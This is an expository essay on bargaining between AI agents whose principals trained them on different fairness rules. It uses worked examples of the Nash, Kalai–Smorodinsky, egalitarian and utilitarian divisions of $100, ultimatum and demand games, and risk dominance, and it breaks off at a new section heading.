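# Bargaining between AI agents that hold different ideas of a fair division

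## The bargaining problem and the main rules for dividing a gain

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, unions and employers over wages, and governments over how much each will cut pollution. AI agents, programs that act for a person, a company or a state, may take over some of this bargaining. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them without coordinating. Two such agents can both want a deal and understand each other's interests perfectly, yet fail to reach one because each insists on a different idea of a fair division. The concepts for analysing that failure come from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results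 depend on what others decide.

### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who have "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". His examples were a single seller facing a single buyer, two nations trading, and an employer facing a union. Such a bargaining problem arises when several agreements would benefit all parties, but the parties rank them differently.

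A bargaining problem consists of the set of possible agreements and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, which must agree with the Union on the tariff it will charge on European goods. If the talks fail, the country stays outside the Union and keeps its old tariff. Any agreement needs the consent of both sides, but either side can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing to agree.

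The theory represents how much each party values an outcome as a number, called its utility. Because parties may agree to toss a coin, gambles have utilities too. A coin toss between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 0 is worth 5. Each person's scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying all their utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change their choices. Nash used this freedom to set the utility of no agreement at zero for both sides.

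An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. This rules out waste but very little else, since when two people who both want more money divide $100, every split that hands out the whole sum is Pareto-optimal, even if one person gets everything.

Several agreements can be Pareto-optimal, so the parties need a further rule to choose among them. A division rule (the literature says "bargaining solution") picks one agreement from a bargaining problem. Many division rules pick the outcome that scores highest on a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for all parties together. Stastny and colleagues treat it as uncontroversial that a welfare function's best outcome should be Pareto-optimal and that the function should be impartial, meaning that the score stays the same if the parties swap places.

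Kıbrıs distinguishes two uses of a division rule. Nash meant his rule to predict what negotiators will agree to, while others read such rules as advice of the kind an arbitrator might give. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes, and thought it reasonable that they would agree to his solution. They might not agree to it if each favoured a different rule.

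### Four division rules

The two parties' utilities are u and v, and their utilities at the disagreement point are u₀ and v₀. The symbols U and V stand for the most utility each party could get from any agreement that the other finds at least as good as no agreement.

The Nash rule is to maximise the product of the two gains:

(u − u₀) × (v − v₀)

The rationale is proportional: a shift in the terms is worth making if it raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Nash did not start from the product, however. He started from axioms, properties that a division rule ought to have, and proved that only the product rule has all four of his:

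- Pareto-optimality: the rule never picks a wasteful agreement.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of one party's utility does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it stays the choice.

The proof starts by changing the units so that the agreement with the largest product sits at (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. If any available agreement had utilities adding up to more than 2, some lottery between that agreement and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. So all the agreements fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line u + v = 2. Symmetry and Pareto-optimality require the rule to choose (1, 1) from that larger set. The original set is smaller but still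 contains (1, 1), so contraction independence requires the rule to choose (1, 1) there too.

The Nash rule violates individual monotonicity, the axiom that a party should not lose when new agreements become possible, provided the other side's best attainable result stays the same. Suppose the options are (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and lotteries among them, with a disagreement point of zero. The Nash rule picks (75, 75). If the option (100, 70) is added, the first party's best result is still 100, and the second party can get more than before whenever the first gets more than 75. Yet the Nash rule now picks (100, 70), so the second party drops from 75 to 70.

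Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to exactly one rule. They kept three of Nash's and, as Kıbrıs recounts, put individual monotonicity in place of contraction independence. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is to maximise the smaller of two fractions:

(u − u₀) / (U − u₀) and (v − v₀) / (V − v₀)

Each fraction is the share a party gets of the most it could have hoped for, and in a two-party problem the rule makes the two shares equal. In the example just given, it raises both parties from 75 to about 76.9 when the new option becomes available. The rule violates contraction independence, because removing an agreement that nobody was going to choose can change the result if that agreement offered one party the most it could have hoped for.

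The egalitarian rule is to maximise the smaller of the two gains themselves:

u − u₀ and v − v₀

Its rationale is that both parties should gain equally from cooperating. It satisfies an even stronger form of monotonicity, under which no party loses when the set of possible agreements grows. However, it is not scale invariant, because two gains that are equal in one set of units can be unequal in another. In some problems, the rule also selects equal gains even though one party could gain more without the other losing anything, which is why Stastny and colleagues add Pareto-optimality as a separate condition.

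The utilitarian rule is to maximise the plain sum:

u + v

The utilitarian rule counts a unit of utility the same whoever receives it, so resources should go where they add the most utility. This rule, too, violates scale invariance. Because its formula does not include the disagreement point, it can select an agreement that leaves one party worse off than no deal, unless it is restricted to agreements that both parties would accept.

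### Dividing $100

Suppose A and B can divide $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If B gets y dollars, A gets 100 − y. A's utility is 100 − y, the number of dollars A gets, and B's utility is 5√y. Every dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to A, while the first dollar is worth 5 units to B and the hundredth only about a quarter of a unit.

Under the utilitarian rule, they maximise 100 − y + 5√y. When one more dollar moves to B, A loses 1 unit and B gains about 5/(2√y) units. The loss and gain are equal when √y = 2.5, so B receives $6.25. Beyond that point, A would lose more from each dollar moved than B would gain.

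Under the Nash rule, the agents maximise (100 − y) × 5√y. Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − y = 2y, so y = 100/3 and B receives $33.33.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its maximum utility, which is 100 for A and 5√100 = 50 for B. If B receives y dollars, then (100 − y)/100 = 5√y/50. Substituting s = √y/10 gives 1 − s² = s, whose positive solution is s ≈ 0.618. B therefore receives 100s², or about $38.20, and each party gets about 61.8% of its maximum utility.

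The egalitarian rule requires 100 − y = 5√y. Substituting r = √y gives r² + 5r − 100 = 0, so r = 7.808. B receives $60.96, and both have a utility of 39.04.

| Rule | B's dollars | A's utility | B's utility | B's dollars after doubling the units of B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $6.25 | 93.75 | 12.50 | $25.00 |
| Nash | $33.33 | 66.67 | 28.87 | $33.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $38.20 | 61.80 | 30.90 | $38.20 |
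| Egalitarian | $60.96 | 39.04 | 39.04 | $38.20 |

B's share varies almost tenfold, from $6.25 to $60.96, even though every division is Pareto-optimal and comes from an impartial rule. Negotiators for A and B can therefore each make a respectable argument for the figure that favors their own side.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give B less than half because B's square-root utility makes it averse to risk. B would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100. If B valued every dollar alike, as A does, both rules would split the money equally. Kıbrıs notes that under either rule a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. His tariff example has the same structure as this one, with a risk-averse candidate country in B's place, and yields the same proportions, with a tariff of one third under Nash and 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The egalitarian rule gives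 B more than half, because B needs more dollars than A to reach the same utility.

The last column of the table repeats the exercise with B's utility written as 10√y instead of 5√y, which changes only the units. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky answers stay the same, but the utilitarian answer quadruples and the egalitarian one falls by more than a third, because those two rules compare A's utility with B's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes the objection that this is like adding apples to oranges, but notes that the comparison makes good sense when utility stands for willingness to pay, measured in money. An agent that applies the utilitarian or egalitarian rule therefore needs an exchange rate between its own side's utility and the other side's, which the bargaining problem does not supply.

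The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules agree at one particular exchange rate between the two utilities. If B's utility is about 11.55√y, all three give B $33.33. Rachmilevitch credits the economist John Harsanyi with first proving that such a rate exists.

A cap on B's share shows how the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ. Suppose a law forbids B to take more than $50. Of the four rules, only the egalitarian would have given B that much without the cap. Under the Nash rule, B's share stays at $33.33. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, it falls from $38.20 to $26.79, because the most B could hope for has dropped from 50 units to 35.36. This drop could be seen as a fault or as the purpose of the rule. Thomson's survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) reports that Luce and Raiffa criticised Nash's axiom, usually called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", in 1957. They argued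 that when the lost options were mainly good for one party, the choice arguably ought to move against that party. Nash had misgivings about the axiom himself. Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence" because the usual name rather prejudges whether the lost options matter.

### Four games

Games model the moves by which parties reach or fail to reach an agreement, which a division rule leaves out. The central concept is equilibrium, a set of strategies (one for each party) from which no party gains by deviating alone. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, stress that equilibrium identifies stable outcomes without explaining how anyone arrives at them. Most bargaining games have several equilibria, so the parties still have to choose among them.

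In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They choose at the same time. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, meeting at Bach gives utilities of (2, 1), meeting at Stravinsky gives (1, 2), and missing each other gives both zero. Both meetings are equilibria, and tossing a fair coin that both can see is an obvious way to choose between them. Stastny and colleagues use a lopsided version in which Bach gives (4, 1) and Stravinsky (2, 2). This version has no obvious solution because Bach has the largest sum of utilities, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and a fair coin toss between them, worth (3, 1.5) on average, has the largest product.

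The demand game comes from *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), in which Nash tried to derive a solution from a model of the negotiation as well as from axioms. In its simplest form, two players simultaneously state how much of a sum they want. If the demands fit within the sum, each player gets what they demanded; if not, both get their disagreement payoffs. Suppose the sum is $100 and the disagreement payoffs are zero. Any two demands that add up to $100 form an equilibrium, because a player who asked for less would get less and a player who asked for more would get nothing. Two demands for the full $100 also form an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by lowering only their own demand. In the version Nash published in 1953, as Kıbrıs describes it, incompatible demands lead to the disagreement payoffs only with some probability, and otherwise both players receive what they asked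 for.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, and there is no second offer. Werner Güth and colleagues published the first experiment with the game in 1982. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) explains that any division can be an equilibrium, because if the responder will refuse everything below $40, then $40 is the proposer's best offer. But a responder who cares only about money has no reason to carry out that threat once the proposer has made a smaller offer. The standard prediction is that a proposer who knows this will keep nearly everything.

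The dictator game removes the responder's veto, so one player divides the money and the other receives whatever is left. In an early form, from 1986, the dictator could only split $20 evenly, or keep $18 and give the recipient $2. *Preferences over Income Distributions* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2007) traces the classic form, in which the dictator may choose any split of a fixed sum, to *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994). The purpose was to interpret the ultimatum game, where a generous offer may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. Recipients in the dictator game can't reject the split, so fear of rejection can't explain a dictator's generosity.

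## How incompatible division rules cause breakdown

Suppose A and B divide their $100 through the demand game, in which both get nothing if their claims total more than $100. A follows the Nash rule and claims $66.67. B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and claims $38.20. The claims total $104.87, which is $4.87 too much, so both get nothing. Either agent would have done far better by accepting the other's claim, which would have left A with $61.80 or B with $33.33.

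If the agents swap rules, A claims $61.80 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and B claims $33.33 under Nash. These claims total $95.13, so both can be met, but $4.87 is left unallocated.

More generally, suppose A's rule gives B $a and B's rule gives B $b. A then claims $(100 − a) and B claims $b, so the claims total $(100 + b − a), which exceeds $100 exactly when b > a. The deal therefore fails when each side holds the rule that favours it. If each holds the rule that favours the other, the claims total less than $100 and the remainder is wasted.

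| Total of the two claims | B: utilitarian | B: Nash | B: Kalai–Smorodinsky | B: egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: utilitarian | $100.00 | $127.08 | $131.95 | $154.71 |
| A: Nash | $72.92 | $100.00 | $104.87 | $127.63 |
| A: Kalai–Smorodinsky | $68.05 | $95.13 | $100.00 | $122.76 |
| A: egalitarian | $45.29 | $72.37 | $77.24 | $100.00 |

If principals picked rules at random, surpluses would be as common as clashes. But A's principal has an obvious reason to prefer the utilitarian rule and B's to prefer the egalitarian one, and that pair gives the largest overshoot in the table. Both principals may be sincere, since people often believe that the principle that favours them is the fairer one.

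A surplus is also easier to repair than a clash. If A and B can talk after naming their sums, both gain from almost any way of sharing the leftover $4.87. After a clash, at least one of them has to give up money that it is due under its own rule.

### Where a clash can arise

Whether two reasonable rules can conflict depends on the game. Stastny and colleagues start with coordination problems, which are games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria where the players do badly if they aim at different ones. In pure coordination, the players' interests are identical, so they have nothing to argue about. They can still fail to coordinate, as when two friends who would be equally happy at either concert miss each other because of a bad phone line.

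In a bargaining problem, the players rank the equilibria differently. The problem is symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also attainable. For example, two players might choose between a Bach concert, which gives them payoffs of (3, 2), and a Stravinsky concert, which gives them (2, 3). If they decide by flipping a fair coin that both can see, each gets 2.5 on average. Compared with either concert, the coin raises the product of the payoffs from 6 to 6.25 and the smaller payoff from 2 to 2.5. It leaves the sum at 5, so a utilitarian has no objection either. The players can therefore agree to use the coin without agreeing on why it is fair.

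In the asymmetric version, with payoffs of (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the rules don't all pick the same outcome. The utilitarian rule picks Bach, the egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules pick a fair coin toss between the two. Kalai–Smorodinsky picks the coin toss because it gives each player three quarters of their maximum payoff, 3 out of 4 for the first and 1.5 out of 2 for the second.

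All four rules are impartial, but they support three different plans. If one player is a utilitarian and the other an egalitarian, they go to different concerts and get nothing, whichever player holds which rule. When the first player is the egalitarian, each goes to the concert the other prefers. Generosity on both sides is harmless when players divide money, because modest claims can fit within the total, but it fails when they must make the same choice.

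Impartial rules still exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but no impartial welfare function would favour (1, 11), which has a smaller total and leaves the worse-off player with 1 instead of 10. A second player who holds out for it is being greedy. Stastny and colleagues reserve the term "normative disagreement" for agents whose principals trained them on inconsistent welfare functions, each based on a principle.

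### Other reasons why deals fail

Scholars of international relations have long asked why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both states would prefer to war. He argued that essentially two things can keep rational states from reaching it. They may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain.

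*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the trade-off between risk and return that private information creates. Suppose A can make B a single offer to divide $100, and B has an alternative worth either $10 or $50. A doesn't know which, but thinks there is a three in four chance that it's $10. Offering $50 secures the deal and leaves A with $50. Offering just over $10 leaves A with almost $90 three times out of four, or about $67.50 on average. A does better on average with the low offer, so one deal in four fails. B can't prevent this by announcing that its alternative is worth $50, because it would say the same if the alternative were worth only $10.

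Parties that can't commit to keeping a deal may fail to reach one, even when they have no secrets from each other. Powell traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that expects its rival to grow much stronger may fight now, because the rival can't bind itself to honour today's terms later.

Powell argues that indivisible goods, such as a holy site that both sides want whole, are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of breakdown. Because fighting harms both sides, both would prefer some agreement to war, such as drawing lots with each side's odds set to its chance of winning a battle. The difficulty is getting the loser of the draw to hand over the site.

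None of these explanations covers A and B in the demand game. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which classifies the ways advanced AI systems might come into conflict, explains that Fearon assumed agents coordinate on a Pareto-optimal equilibrium whenever one exists. Without that assumption, miscoordination is another possible cause of conflict. The same work distinguishes an inability to commit from incompatible commitments, which are almost the opposite problem and the reason A and B fail, since each has committed too firmly.

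The causes of breakdown need different remedies. Researchers can tell the causes apart by changing one factor and checking whether the agents then reach a deal.

| Cause | What blocks the deal | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | One side misjudges what the other will accept | Verified disclosure of interests and alternatives |
| Inability to commit | One side expects the other to break the agreement | An enforceable contract |
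| Indivisible good | No way of cutting up the good satisfies both | Side payments, or a lottery that both will honour |
| Greed | One side wants more than an impartial rule would give it | A refusal that makes the demand unprofitable |
| Normative disagreement | Each side claims what its own rule gives it | The same rule for both sides, with nothing else changed |

Researchers can run the last of these tests on software by changing an agent's rule while keeping its payoffs, information and ability to commit fixed. With states, they have to rely on history. If ignorance is the cause, a dispute should ease as the parties learn about each other. Powell points out that Britain became more certain in 1939 that it would not satisfy Hitler, and that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, long enough for fighters to learn each other's strength. This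 suggests that private information isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the parties had different ideas of fairness, since an inability to commit would also remain after they had learned about each other.

There is a good case that normative disagreement is a kind of ignorance. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* describes two AI teams that separately train populations of agents to be "fair". The populations settle into different equilibria and fail when they meet. A commenter objected that this is one instance of not knowing everything about the other player, and that results should be fairly good if even one side knows its partner. The arithmetic supports the commenter, because if A knows that B will claim $38.20 regardless, A's best reply is to claim $61.80, and the deal succeeds.

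Agent A needs to know agent B's strategy, and full knowledge of B's tastes and alternatives doesn't provide it. A must also be free to act on what it knows. If both agents have fixed policies, the deal can fail even if each can read the other's code. If both are flexible, they know that one of them should give way but not which one.

### Why refuse an offer that beats nothing?

If the standard prediction for the ultimatum game is right, even a brief conversation should end this kind of breakdown. B would rather have the $33.33 A offers than nothing, so B should accept it.

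Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, considers two AI systems bargaining over territory, where a rejected offer means war. He argues that the responder may still be committed to refusing unfair offers, because the commitment makes it harder to exploit. A system that accepts every Pareto-optimal proposal would never cause a breakdown, but its counterparts could take nearly everything, and developers would probably not want to deploy it.

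Suppose some proposers learn B's policy and offer the least that B will take, while the rest always offer the Nash figure of $33.33. If B accepts any offer, the adaptable proposers offer $1, and B's utility is 5 with them and 28.87 with the others. If B refuses everything below $38.20, B's utility is 30.90 with the adaptable proposers and zero with the others. Refusing offers below $38.20 gives B a higher average utility when more than about 53% of proposers are adaptable.

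However, a floor of $33.33 would serve B better than a floor of $38.20 unless more than about 93% of proposers were adaptable. The risk of exploitation is a good reason to have some floor, but a much weaker reason to set it exactly where an agent's preferred division rule puts it. In this example, the gap between the two floors causes the breakdown.

Whether an agent gains by refusing low offers also depends on others noticing the refusals. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) describes how a responder who meets the same proposer repeatedly can reject low offers early in the hope of better ones later. Reputation can give a responder the same reason to reject low offers from different proposers. According to *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014), Nowak and colleagues showed in 2000 that agents stop accepting low offers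 when others learn that they accept them and make them more low offers as a result. The 2014 paper adds that if agents take turns as proposer and responder, any shared split gives each of them half on average, so reputation can help them settle on a split without making it a generous one. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* notes that strategic reasons for rejecting no longer apply when the proposer and responder are unlikely to meet again.

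In a one-off, high-stakes encounter, where refusing looks worst, the case for refusal has to rest on timing. B's refusal is irrational if B decides after seeing the offer, but B may have acquired its policy much earlier. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested this idea in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* by letting people commit themselves before an ultimatum game. Responders took advantage of the opportunity, though less than theory predicts.

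When both sides can try to commit to a demand, they may lock themselves into incompatible positions. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) recounts a 1982 result by Vincent Crawford, from a model where each side alone knows what it would lose by backing down. Disagreement can occur, and when large losses are improbable, every equilibrium carries some risk of it. This may be because each side then expects the other to back down, so both are tempted to commit.

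An AI agent might acquire such a commitment without anyone planning it. Torges suggests that training could favour agents that refuse bad offers, or that agents could learn to do so by imitating people. There is some evidence for both. He also mentions commitment races, in which developers hurry to bind their systems first.

An agent can learn from reward alone to hold out for a fair split. *Decoding fairness* (2024) simulated pairs of players in the ultimatum game who used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps updating its estimate of each action's long-run reward. Fair splits emerged when the players gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. Because the players learned by interacting, the result shows how agents can come to share a standard, but not what happens when agents with different standards meet.

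People in Western societies reject offers below 20% of the total about half the time, as *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* reports. A language model trained on human writing might learn to do the same by imitation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews several studies in which models rejected low offers unless told to act as pure maximisers, though results varied between models and prompts. Later training can weaken this habit. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites findings that fairness in models' bargaining comes from pretraining, the stage at which they learn to predict text, and that further training for reward alone made outcomes lopsided in a negotiation task.

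Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a more direct test on twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. He showed each model offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In the ordinary game, where accepting any offer earns more than refusing, four models had a cut-off between 25 and 50 points, and two others refused almost every offer. He then changed the game so that refusing earned 40 points. Only the model trained for step-by-step reasoning moved its cut-off to the right place. Another refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it seems to have remembered the cut-off people typically use. A third accepted every offer in both games, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

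Some models, without being told to, turn down offers that would benefit them. But these models are far weaker than the best current ones, and imitating people doesn't guarantee such refusals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers in a trading game. The agents that often refused were Bayesian programs built to maximise their own gain, so frequent refusal doesn't prove that an agent has a sense of fairness.

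Principals may not want their agents to stop rejecting unfair offers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged a model's rejection of an unfair offer on somebody's behalf to be as appropriate as a human's. Human raters who share this view could reinforce such rejections during training.

### Sincere and strategic appeals to fairness

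An agent that rejects an offer as unfair may be applying a rule it would apply in any position, or it may have decided what it wants and then looked for a rule that supports it. In the $100 example, an opportunistic B would cite the egalitarian rule and ask for $60.96.

It could do even better by manipulating the exchange rate between the two sides' utilities. If B's utility is k√y, the utilitarian rule gives B k²/4 dollars, which reaches the whole $100 when k is 20. The utilitarian rule can therefore justify any division of the money at some exchange rate, so an agent that cites an impartial rule may still be acting greedily.

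A better test is to make the agent switch seats while keeping the exchange rate fixed, which is easy to do with a program but hard with a government. An agent that sincerely follows Kalai–Smorodinsky claims $38.20 in B's seat and $61.80 in A's. An opportunist claims $60.96 in B's seat on egalitarian grounds, then switches to utilitarian grounds in A's seat and claims $93.75.

An agent that invokes a fairness rule opportunistically should drop it once it expects to do worse by holding out than by conceding. An agent that sincerely believes in its rule may hold out anyway, though an argument about the rule might change its mind. This gives the opportunist a reason to pretend to be sincere, since its counterpart has more reason to concede if it thinks the opportunist won't. An agent's sincerity is then private information, and a single negotiation can fail both because the rules conflict and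 because one agent can't tell whether the other is sincere.

An agent can pass the test even if its principal chose the rule out of self-interest. A principal who always expects to be in B's position can choose the egalitarian rule for the $60.96 it gives B, then train an agent to follow it with perfect consistency. Self-interest can also affect flexible agents. Stastny and colleagues note that an agent able to follow several welfare functions might give more weight to the ones it prefers, which makes it less robust against counterparts with the opposite preference.

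## Selecting one agreement among many equilibria

A and B would avoid their clash if each could work out which split to aim for from the game alone, without relying on an idea of fairness. Game theorists have proposed several criteria for choosing one equilibrium out of many. The best-developed criterion, risk dominance, selects the same split as the Nash rule.

### Why rational play does not settle the split

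Any two claims that add up to $100 form an equilibrium of the demand game, so A and B have 10,001 equilibria to choose from, even counting only whole cents. A party with a good alternative can rule out splits that leave it worse off than no deal, but A and B get nothing if they fail to agree, so they can't rule out any splits this way.

Some equilibria are also wasteful. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that players may randomise between claiming $30 and claiming $70. A claim of $30 always succeeds, but a claim of $70 succeeds only if the other player claims $30. If both players value every dollar equally, the two claims are equally good when the other player claims $30 three times in seven. When both randomise in that proportion, neither can gain by changing strategy, yet the deal fails about a third of the time and each player averages only $30.

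Knowing that the other side is rational doesn't help much, because A's claim of $66.67 and B's claim of $38.20 are each the best reply to a claim the other might make. A selection criterion is meant to give both agents the same expectation.

### Payoff dominance and focal points

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every party does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium. This criterion rules out the equilibrium in which both parties claim the full $100, since both would prefer any split that gives each of them something. But payoff dominance can't be used to choose among the efficient splits, in this or any other bargaining problem, because moving from one to another always makes somebody worse off.

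Schelling proposed that people can coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. Rasmusen notes that economists often treat an even split as the focal point when two players divide a pie. Stastny and colleagues explain that symmetry matters because every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, which gives the players a natural target. An asymmetric bargaining problem may have no natural target.

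A and B's problem is symmetric in dollars but not in utility. If both agents look at the money, $50 each stands out, although none of the four division rules produces it. If both look at utilities, the division that equalizes them might stand out instead, which would give B $60.96. The focal division therefore depends on how an agent represents the problem, and two companies that build their agents separately may choose different representations.

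A division rule can be a focal point, just as a particular split can. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reviews several rules and concludes that the Nash rule may be a good Schelling point (another name for a focal point). This could work between agents whose designers know bargaining theory and judge its rules similarly.

### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed risk dominance in a 1988 book on equilibrium selection. The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is payoff-dominant, but it is risky for a hunter who doubts the other will join in.

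Risk dominance compares equilibria by the product of the losses each party would suffer by deviating alone. When both hunters pursue the stag, one who switches to hares loses 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. When both hunt hares, one who switches to the stag loses 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. Hunting hares has the larger product, so it is risk-dominant.

The same test can compare the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits of A and B's $100. If they start at the Nash split and A alone switches to its Kalai–Smorodinsky claim, A asks for less and loses the difference. If B alone switches, the claims exceed $100 and B loses everything. If they start at the Kalai–Smorodinsky split instead, A loses everything by switching alone, while B loses only a little. The table gives the losses in utility, calculated from unrounded figures.

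| Split | A's loss from deviating alone | B's loss from deviating alone | Product of losses | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4.86 | 28.87 | 140.4 | 1,924.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.80 | 2.03 | 125.7 | 1,909.8 |

The Nash split has the larger product of losses, so it risk-dominates the other split. It also has the larger product of gains, which the Nash rule maximises. The gap is 14.7 in both columns.

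A little algebra shows why the gaps match. Let one split give A and B utilities of a and b, and let the other give them a′ and b′, where a is larger than a′ and b is smaller than b′. No agreement is worth zero to both. The products of losses are:

First split: (a − a′) × b = ab − a′b

Second split: a′ × (b′ − b) = a′b′ − a′b

Both expressions subtract the same term, a′b, so the first is larger exactly when ab is larger than a′b′. Comparing losses from deviation is therefore equivalent to comparing Nash products, so risk dominance, like the Nash rule, needs no exchange rate between the agents' utilities.

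Harsanyi and Selten had proved the link for a simpler game, in which the players get nothing unless their claims add up to exactly the available sum. Any mismatch makes both players lose their whole gain, so the product of losses equals the Nash product. *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (Kamijo, 2023) extended the result to the demand game, for a very wide class of utility functions. The proof also covers players who may make any claim, because a claim between the two candidates is never a best reply.

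### The beliefs behind the product

Multiplying losses is a shortcut for reasoning about uncertainty that Kamijo sets out in full. A knows that the choice is between the two splits, but not which one B expects. A therefore supposes that B assigns some probability to A making the larger claim of $66.67. B's safe claim of $33.33 would earn B 28.87 whichever claim A makes. The bolder claim of $38.20 would earn B 30.90 if A makes the smaller claim and nothing if A makes the larger one, so B should make the safe claim if it puts the probability of the larger claim above 6.6%.

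A does not know what probability B assigns to A playing safe, so it treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It concludes that B will play safe with a probability of 93.4%. Claiming $66.67 then earns A 62.28 on average, slightly more than the certain 61.80 from the smaller claim. B reasons the same way and expects A to play safe with a probability of 92.7%. The bolder claim would earn B 28.65 on average, slightly less than the certain 28.87, so B plays safe and the two agents arrive at the Nash split.

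The margins are thin, however. A would do better to ask for $61.80 if it thought there was even a 10% chance that B would claim $38.20, and B would do better to claim $38.20 if it were 95% sure that A would settle for $61.80. Treating every probability as equally likely is a convention, and agents that start from other beliefs can end up in the clash that risk dominance was supposed to prevent. Stastny and colleagues similarly note that agents may disagree about which beliefs a reasonable agent should hold, as well as which outcomes are fair.

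The agents also need the same facts. Suppose A believes that B's utility rises with the square root of its money, but B knows that the power is 0.6. Even if both apply risk dominance correctly, A claims $66.67 and B claims $37.50, and the deal fails.

Two agents that both use risk dominance can choose different splits if they consider different candidates. An agent that considers only the two sides' opening positions, the utilitarian and egalitarian splits, chooses the egalitarian one, whose Nash product is about 1,524, compared with 1,172 for the utilitarian one. An agent that considers every possible split chooses the Nash split instead.

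In the lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), risk dominance does not select either equilibrium. A player who deviates alone gets nothing, so the products of losses are 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 2 = 4. Kamijo's result for the demand game likewise treats tied splits as equivalent. The tie depends on the exact numbers. If the first player valued Bach at 4.1, risk dominance would select Bach, and at 3.9 it would select Stravinsky. An agent's payoff estimates will seldom be accurate enough to decide a case this close.

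### Sharing a coin

The players can break the tie by flipping a coin that both can see. They agree to go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. Once the coin lands, each expects the other to follow it, so neither gains by going elsewhere. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium, in which players act on a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it.

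The signal must be shared. Without a common signal, the game still has an equilibrium in which the players randomise separately. The first player chooses Bach two times in three, the second one time in three, and they end up at different concerts five times in nine. Their average payoffs are 1.33 and 0.67, so both would do better by attending either concert together.

But a coin need not be fair. If it comes up Bach with probability p, the average payoffs are 2 + 2p for the first player and 2 − p for the second. Every value of p from 0 to 1 gives a correlated equilibrium, so the players now have infinitely many lotteries to choose from instead of two meetings. The division rules that selected different concerts now select different values of p, and the players must agree on p before the coin can keep them from going to different concerts.

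### Nash's smoothing argument

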